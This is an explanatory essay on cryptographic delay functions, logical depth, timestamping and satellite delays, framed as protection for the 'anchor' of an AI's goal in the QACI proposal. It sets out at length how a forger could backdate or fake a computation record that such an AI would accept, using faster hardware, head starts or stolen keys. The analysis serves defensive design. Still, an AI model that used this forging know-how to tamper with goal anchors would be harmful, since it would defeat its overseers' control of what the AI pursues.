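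Even if many-worlds is true, forgers could not make a correct guess more likely by killing themselves in every branch where the guess fails. This way of postselecting is an example of what Aaronson calls *anthropic computing*, in which people arrange to exist only if a computer gives the desired output. All the survivors would see a correct guess, but their branches would have no more weight than before, and everyone else would almost certainly see a failed forger die. Leake's dialogue makes a related point about quantum immortality, the idea that people always find themselves in a branch where they survived. One character says it might explain how somebody got here, but it "doesn't help you save the future".

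The forger would gain real power if a branch's weight were something other than its squared amplitude, such as the size of its amplitude. Two quantum coin tosses split a branch into four, each with half the original amplitude. The total weight stays the same when amplitudes are squared, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1, but it would double if they weren't, since 4 × 1/2 = 2.

A forger could exploit this by guessing 256 bits, checking them, and tossing another 512 coins only if the guess was right. Those tosses would multiply the weight of the successful guess by 2^256, making it equal to the combined weight of all the failures.

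| How branches count | Share of weight for a correct 256-bit guess | Extra tosses needed to raise it to half |
|---|---|---|
| By squared amplitude | 2^−256 | No number is enough |
| By amplitude | 2^−256 | 512 |
| All branches equally | 2^−256 | 256 |
| Only branches with a correct guess (postselection) | 1 | None |

Aaronson proves more generally that if the probability of an outcome depended on any fixed power of the amplitude other than the square, quantum computers could simulate postselection and solve every problem in PP. He regards that much computing power as extravagant and suggests that this may help explain why probabilities depend on the square.

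Aaronson doesn't discuss AI goals, but the result supports Leake and Persson's choice of squared amplitudes in QACI, because a forger can't increase the weight of a lucky guess by splitting the branch that contains it. Their rescaling step is more like postselection. It ignores futures that contain no signed answer and gives the remaining answers the full weight, so a guess could matter when none of them is honest.

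### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* as an answer to a more general question about lucky guesses, namely when an object is itself evidence of a long computation. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) treats a short program that produces an object as a plausible explanation of it, so the running time of the shortest such program is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

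A string of a million ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of a million coin tosses is also shallow. No program much shorter than the string can produce it, but a program that contains the whole string prints it quickly. Bennett gives the digits of π as an example of something deeper. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes an early version of the idea, in which a deep structure is "superficially random but subtly redundant", a description that also fits the values in a hash chain.

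In the full definition, an object is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that produces it in less than time d is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. The extra bits are arbitrary assumptions that a slower explanation could do without.

Suppose somebody publishes a list of a million checkpoints from a long hash chain. A short program can produce the list by running the chain. If no shortcut exists, a program that took half the time would have to contain about half the checkpoints as data, or around 128 million bits. The list is therefore deep with very high significance. A single 256-bit output might not be deep, since a program that prints it is probably shorter than one that contains SHA-256.

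Under Bennett's *slow-growth law*, no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a random process can't do so "with much probability" either. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces this summary from his 1988 paper, and *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof of the law.

Bennett illustrates the slow-growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. A single bacterium can quickly fill the flask with bacteria, since copying something deep adds little depth. Without the bacterium, thermodynamics would still allow the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture, but the law makes a quick change extremely unlikely.

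The same reasoning applies to a forger who tosses coins. The tosses almost always give a shallow string. To get a deep one quickly, the forger must correctly guess roughly the s bits that the slow computation would have supplied, so under many-worlds the successful branches have a combined weight of about 2^−s. The law doesn't rule out such branches. Bennett doesn't write about anchors or QACI, so this too is a comparison.

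Depth also distinguishes a delay function's input from its output. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it makes a computer start a long computation that eventually ends. A delay function's input is like this. It determines the output but is no evidence that anyone has computed it, and it may even be random. The relevant measure for the output is its depth *relative to* the input. An output is deep in this sense if every nearly shortest program that computes it from the input is slow.

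Logical depth can't replace a proof of sequential work. Bennett's basic measure is running time on one computer, so a result that a million machines could find together in a second might look as deep as one that requires a million successive steps. He notes that a definition could account for parallelism. Depth is also impractical to check, because proving that an object is deep can take exponential effort and nobody can prove in general that an object is shallow. A verifiable delay function avoids this problem by relying on assumptions about one particular computation.

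Even a deep object can arise by chance. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, discusses random fluctuations that produce convincing records of events that never happened. In a universe that settles into equilibrium and lasts long enough, such false records could vastly outnumber true ones. Scientists who trust their records must therefore assume that they live unusually early in the universe's history, and Bennett says that observation can't support this assumption. Leake and Persson's formula includes a similar assumption, since all computing steps after the first million together receive less than a millionth of the time factor's total.

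## From computing steps to dates

A forger who has no shortcut, no quantum computer and no lucky branch must carry out every step of the chain, but may use a very fast machine. A valid proof shows that somebody performed N successive steps. If the fastest machine in existence performs v steps per second, the work took at least N/v seconds. Cryptography can establish N, but v depends on engineering, and a checker has to estimate it without seeing the forger's hardware.

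The blockchain Chia, which uses a VDF as a clock, shows how much v can vary. Chia Network's *We're Going to Ludicrous Speed* (2023) gives about 260,000 steps per second for the fastest machines without custom chips, and forecasts 800,000 to a million for a custom chip. At a million steps per second, the chip would finish 31.5 trillion steps in about a year, while the other machines would need almost four. Nearly four years of computation on those machines is therefore evidence that only about one year has passed, or less if a faster, unannounced chip exists.

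### Speed advantages in lotteries and timestamps

How much a speed advantage matters depends on what the delay is for. Boneh and colleagues consider a tenfold advantage acceptable in a lottery. Suppose participants have ten minutes to submit numbers that together determine the winner, and the organisers fear a cheat whose hardware is ten times faster than theirs. If they choose a delay that takes their own machine more than 100 minutes, the cheat can't learn the result before submissions close, and the only drawback is a longer wait.

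For timestamps, they call the same speed advantage "a serious problem". Their example comes from proof-of-stake blockchains, in which voting power depends on how many coins each participant holds. People who sold their coins years ago have little reason to stay honest, and together they could use their old keys to sign a false history that branches off from the real one. A VDF running on the genuine history could show newcomers that this history is the older one. But a forger with a tenfold speed advantage can match a genuine ten-year record in one year.

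Making the computation longer doesn't help, because the forger is ten times faster at any length. If the honest party keeps computing, the forger catches up after about 13 months, when the genuine record is just over eleven years old, and from then on the false history looks older than the genuine one.

A cautious checker could divide every claimed age by ten. A genuine ten-year record would then count as evidence of only one year, and proving ten years would take 100 years of computing.

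### Timestamping with a delay function

A forger can also try to reuse work that the honest party has already done. *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions*, by Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner, presents a scheme that prevents this. Earlier research had shown that timestamping without witnesses is impossible in general, because a forger can simulate today whatever an honest party would have done in the past. The scheme avoids this result by tying the stamp to a computation that takes time.

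They first define an *ideal functionality*, an imaginary record-keeper who notes when each document arrives and later certifies its age. They then prove that a forger attacking the real scheme can achieve nothing that the record-keeper wouldn't also allow, except with negligible probability. The record-keeper has to allow some false claims, since a forger may have a faster chip. If the forger computes α times as fast as the honest party, a false stamp can claim an age of at most

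α × min(time since the forger took control, true age of the document)

Suppose α is 2, and a forger takes over the honest party's machine and signing key on 1 January 2030. On 1 January 2031, the forger can make a six-month-old document look a year old. But no false stamp can show an age of more than two years, so any stamp that shows a greater age is true. In Mahmoody and colleagues' simpler scheme, the limit is α times the document's true age, whenever the forger took over, so a document from 2021 could appear to date from 2011.

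The honest party in the newer scheme runs the delay function continuously. When a document arrives, the party stops the function and creates a block that contains the document, the function's output and the current time. The next run starts from a signed input that includes the time and a hash of this block. To show a document's age, the party presents the chain from the document's block to the latest one.

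The recorded times prevent a forger from making an honest chain appear to cover a longer period. The checker confirms that each run contains enough steps for the time between its recorded start and end. A forger who wants to add ten years has to change the recorded times, which changes the runs' inputs, and each run with a changed input has to be repeated from the beginning. The signatures prevent the forger from preparing runs before stealing the key.

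A forger must therefore start from scratch. In e years, the forger completes αe years' worth of honest steps. To make a record look τ years older than it is, these steps have to cover e + τ years, so the forger needs

e = τ/(α − 1)

| Forger's speed advantage (α) | Minimum age shown by ten years of honest computing | Time needed to backdate a record by ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1 years | 100 years |
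| 2 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 13 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 6 months |

Landerreche and colleagues assume α is at most about 2. They admit they cannot guarantee this, but argue that it is more plausible for sequential work than for work a forger can divide among machines. Their proof also uses an idealised delay function, and they leave open whether Wesolowski's construction meets that ideal.

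The protection weakens over time. *Cryptographic timestamping through sequential work*, an earlier version of the work by Landerreche, Schaffner and Stevens, describes the greatest age a forger can fake as growing linearly. Suppose an AI's goal accepted a continuing record that started in 2026, and a forger took over in 2040. At twice the honest speed, the forger could complete a false record by 2054. At ten times the speed, the forger would need about 19 months.

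The earlier paper also describes a version with several independent provers, in which a forger must corrupt at least half of them. This makes the takeover harder but doesn't slow a forger who has succeeded. Neither paper discusses AI goals.

### Head starts

A forger who knows the input early doesn't need a faster chip. Suppose the honest party writes a document on 1 January 2027 and begins a year-long computation. A forger who wrote a rival document at the start of 2020 and has run the same kind of chip since then would already have a seven-year proof. A chip half as fast would still have completed as many steps as the honest party's chip does in three and a half years.

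The signatures in Landerreche and colleagues' scheme prevent this only if the checker knows whose signature to expect. A forger who sets up a separate prover with a new key controls it from the first day and can start whenever they like. The scheme also doesn't prevent *post-dating*, presenting an old document as new, because the forger can wait and submit the document later.

The chain's input therefore has to include an unpredictable *seed*, like the beacon value in the earlier ten-day example. Apart from copies in a tiny share of branches that guess the seed, a forger can't finish before

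time when the forger learned the seed + N/v

A seed limits the first term, and a bound on the forger's hardware limits the second. An anchor needs both, because a forger who knew the seed a year early gains exactly a year, however fast their hardware is.

### Where a seed can come from

Boneh and colleagues trace the idea of a randomness beacon to Michael Rabin and describe a version based on closing stock prices. Each stock contributes one bit, depending on whether its price rose or fell that day. A trader who can move the prices of ten stocks at the last moment can choose among 2^10, or 1,024, results. If a delay function takes an hour to turn the prices into the beacon value, the market closes before the trader can find out which choice is best.

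This kind of manipulation is worse for a lottery, which must be fair, than for an anchor, whose seed only has to be unpredictable. If the beacon combines several hundred independent price movements, a forger who controls ten of them still can't know the rest in advance, so they can't start computing early. An operator who sees the value before publishing it is more dangerous, because they can start computing before anyone else has the value.

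Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski designed a beacon called Unicorn that doesn't depend on one operator. Each participant publishes a random number, and a hash of all the numbers goes through a delay function. The delay is longer than the submission period, so even the last participant can't predict how their number will affect the result. Boneh and colleagues note that the method needs only one honest participant. In a simpler method, participants commit to hidden numbers and reveal them later, but a cheat can wait to see everyone else's numbers and then refuse to reveal their own.

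Unicorn's delay function gives a small head start to whoever has the fastest hardware. If the official machine takes 100 minutes and a forger's takes 10 minutes, the forger learns the beacon value 90 minutes before everyone else. That head start would make little difference to an anchor that requires a year of computing.

### What a seed shows about who was first

A seed limits how early a chain could have started. But if two rivals take the same seed, attach different documents and each compute N steps, their proofs are equally valid, and a checker who receives them years later can't tell from the cryptography which chain finished first.

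An outside record, such as a hash of the proof published in a newspaper or on a blockchain, can provide the missing date. The honest party has to arrange the record at the time, since nobody can add a reliable one afterwards.

Without such a record, a forger in 2040 can start from a 2026 seed, even without a quantum computer, and claim that the chain took fourteen years. The checker has to know how fast the forger's hardware was to judge that claim.

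A seed also does not show when somebody wrote the document. The honest party could attach a 2026 seed to a text from 1990. This is usually harmless for an anchor, because a forger who wrote a document early still has to wait for the seed before starting the computation.

### The 35-year puzzle

The best public test of a long-range forecast of computing speed is LCS35, a time-lock puzzle that Rivest created in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He wanted it to take 35 years to solve. Solving it would open a time capsule containing objects from the laboratory's history.

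To choose the number of squarings, Rivest estimated that a 1999 computer running Java could do 3,000 per second. He forecast that computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034. The puzzle requires 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with a 2,048-bit modulus, which would have taken about 840 years at the 1999 speed.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the solution on 15 April 2019, fifteen years ahead of schedule. He used an ordinary Intel desktop processor and a free arithmetic library. The computation took three years and three months according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. The shorter time implies an average speed of about 780,000 squarings per second.

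A second team, Cryptophage, solved the puzzle on 10 May 2019 after two months of computing. It ran a squaring method designed by Erdinç Öztürk on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The team averaged about 15 million squarings per second, roughly 20 times Fabrot's speed.

Neither solver found a way to skip squarings, so the sequentiality assumption held. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each one had fallen much more than predicted. The Cryptophage solution took two months of work, but the 1999 forecast would have put it at up to 35 years, about 200 times too long.

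The forecast overestimated clock rates and underestimated other gains in speed. Rivest expected processors to reach about 10 gigahertz by 2012. As Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* points out, desktop processors still hadn't reached that rate in 2019, mainly because of heat. They got faster by doing more work in each clock cycle. The 1999 estimate may also have been low because it used Java, while Fabrot's library was written for fast arithmetic on long numbers.

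Rivest has since set a replacement puzzle. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years, until 2034, but the target was 50 years when Rivest announced the puzzle at a conference.

### Faster squaring

Cryptophage's speed came from parallel hardware inside each squaring. The VDF Alliance, a group that supports research on delay functions, ran a contest in 2019 to see how much faster such hardware could get. Contestants had to square 1,024-bit numbers as quickly as possible on an FPGA. According to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019), five teams submitted ten designs, and the best reduced the time per squaring from an already very fast 50 nanoseconds to 28.6. A later design by one contestant, Eric Pearson, took 25.2 nanoseconds, about half the original time.

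Jane Street describes two of the methods. The first limits how far a carry has to move. When a chip adds two long numbers, a carry at one end can travel all the way to the other, as in 9,999 + 1. The fast designs split each number into 64 pieces and give each piece a spare bit to hold a carry, so a carry only has to move to the next piece.

The second method speeds up the division that follows each squaring. The designer calculates the remainders of many large powers of two in advance and stores them in tables on the chip. The chip then only has to look up the relevant remainders and add them. The contestants could use this method because they knew the modulus beforehand. A forger attacking an anchor with a fixed, public modulus could prepare the same kind of table.

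Another contestant's design used a different multiplication method and took 46 nanoseconds per squaring, but it needed less than half the chip area and about a quarter of the power. A forger who cares only about speed would choose the larger, faster design. These times come from a small contest on reconfigurable hardware, and a custom chip could be faster.

### Physical limits

The laws of physics limit how fast a forger can compute, but the limit is too loose to help much. Light takes about 0.03 nanoseconds to cross a one-centimetre chip. Even if every squaring required a signal to cross the chip once, squarings could be about 750 times faster than Pearson's. Wesolowski and Williams proved a lower bound of nine logic gates for a 2,048-bit squaring, which would also allow much faster squarings.

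Because it is difficult to rule out a faster computer on Earth, Winetraub, Sagi and colleagues (2023) looked for a tighter physical limit. In *SpaceVDF*, a study by the satellite company Cryptosat and the research company Protocol Labs, they propose using satellites to make a delay depend on distance instead of computation. A ground station sends a message to a satellite, which signs it and sends it back. A chain of these exchanges can't finish faster than light could make the same trips.

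The forger may still be able to shorten the other parts of the exchange, such as the time a satellite takes to calculate a signature. If the signal's travel time is μ and the other delays add up to Δ, the forger's greatest advantage is

(μ + Δ)/μ

With standard satellite parts, Δ is about one second. Limiting the forger's advantage to 1.001 requires a travel time of 1,000 seconds, which corresponds to about 800 times the distance to the Moon. With a travel time of one second, the forger could be twice as fast.

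Better equipment would reduce Δ. The study compares several designs:

| Design | Basic delay | Forger's greatest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite in low Earth orbit | 2–15 milliseconds | 2 to 100 times |
| One satellite in geostationary orbit | About 200 milliseconds | 1.005 to 1.05 times |
| One satellite near the Moon's orbit | 1–2 seconds | Less than 1.001 times |
| Two satellites that meet at the poles | 10–45 minutes | Less than 1.001 times |
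| Small satellite with limited solar power | Depends on the computation | About 2 times |

The lunar design achieves its figure only if Δ falls to a millisecond or two, according to the study's formula. Such a satellite would cost about $70 million, though sharing a commercial lunar orbiter could be much cheaper.

In the polar design, two satellites carry a message between them and exchange signatures only when their orbits bring them close together, about every 45 minutes. Their signals would be too weak to reach the ground, so that a forger couldn't relay the message sooner. The last design limits how much energy a computer can use, because a ten-centimetre satellite can collect only about 3.5 watts of sunlight.

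The designs that use signatures give much tighter bounds than any estimate of chip speed, but they require trust in the satellites. A forger who copied the signing keys could produce the entire chain on the ground without waiting for any signals. A checker decades later would see only the signatures and would need other evidence that the keys had stayed in orbit. An RSA modulus poses a similar problem if somebody has kept its factors.

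### Systems that use delay functions

Chia is the main example of a VDF in everyday use. Its participants reserve disk space, and a lottery weighted by the space each has reserved decides who adds the next block. Machines called *timelords* run the delay function and publish a proof about every nine seconds. The outputs determine which participants win.

A forger with a much faster timelord could gain more control over the lottery, so Chia tries to give honest participants the fastest hardware. The company spent more than three and a half years developing its custom chip with partners and sold the first units for $1,000 each. Chia Network (2024) reported that the units had reached buyers around the world and added a dozen countries to the timelord network. This approach works only if no attacker has secretly built much faster hardware.

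Chia was still maintaining its delay function in 2026. Chia Network's *Chia-Network/chia-blockchain 2.6.0* (2026), the release notes for a February update, lists a new version of its VDF software. The next major version concerns the proofs of disk space, the other half of the system. Chia Network's *Changes Coming to 3.0* (2026) schedules the first stage for block 9,562,000, which the company expected the blockchain to reach during 2026.

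By contrast, the Ethereum Foundation put its effort on hold after the attack on MinRoot. The effort needed both a trustworthy function and fast public hardware.

*Ouroboros Phalanx* (CIP-0161) is a proposal to protect the Cardano blockchain against *grinding*, in which an attacker tries many contributions to the network's random numbers and keeps the most favourable. Each attempt would require repeating a long VDF computation. The recommended total is 12 hours of computing in every five-day period, divided among the participants, with about ten minutes for each proof. According to the proposal, this would multiply the computing needed for grinding by about ten billion.

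Custom hardware could speed up the computation fivefold in Chia's case, and according to the proposal, Ethereum allowed for a tenfold speedup. The designers accept this because they want to make each attempt expensive, not to measure elapsed time. An attacker could run many attempts in parallel but would have to pay for all of them. Cardano's proposal still has the status "Proposed" and lists no implementors. Adopting it would require a hard fork, a change to the rules that all participants must install.

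These systems can also adjust as hardware improves. Cardano's participants could vote for a longer computation, and Chia could distribute faster chips. A chip built in 2035 can't influence a lottery that ended in 2026, so a lottery's delay only has to hold until the result is known.

An anchor for an AI's goal has to resist forgers for as long as the AI might accept a forgery, and its makers may be unable to change the required number of steps after launch. A large safety margin also requires the makers to compute for much longer. If a forger's hardware is a thousand times faster than theirs, they have to compute for a thousand years to hold the forger back for one year.
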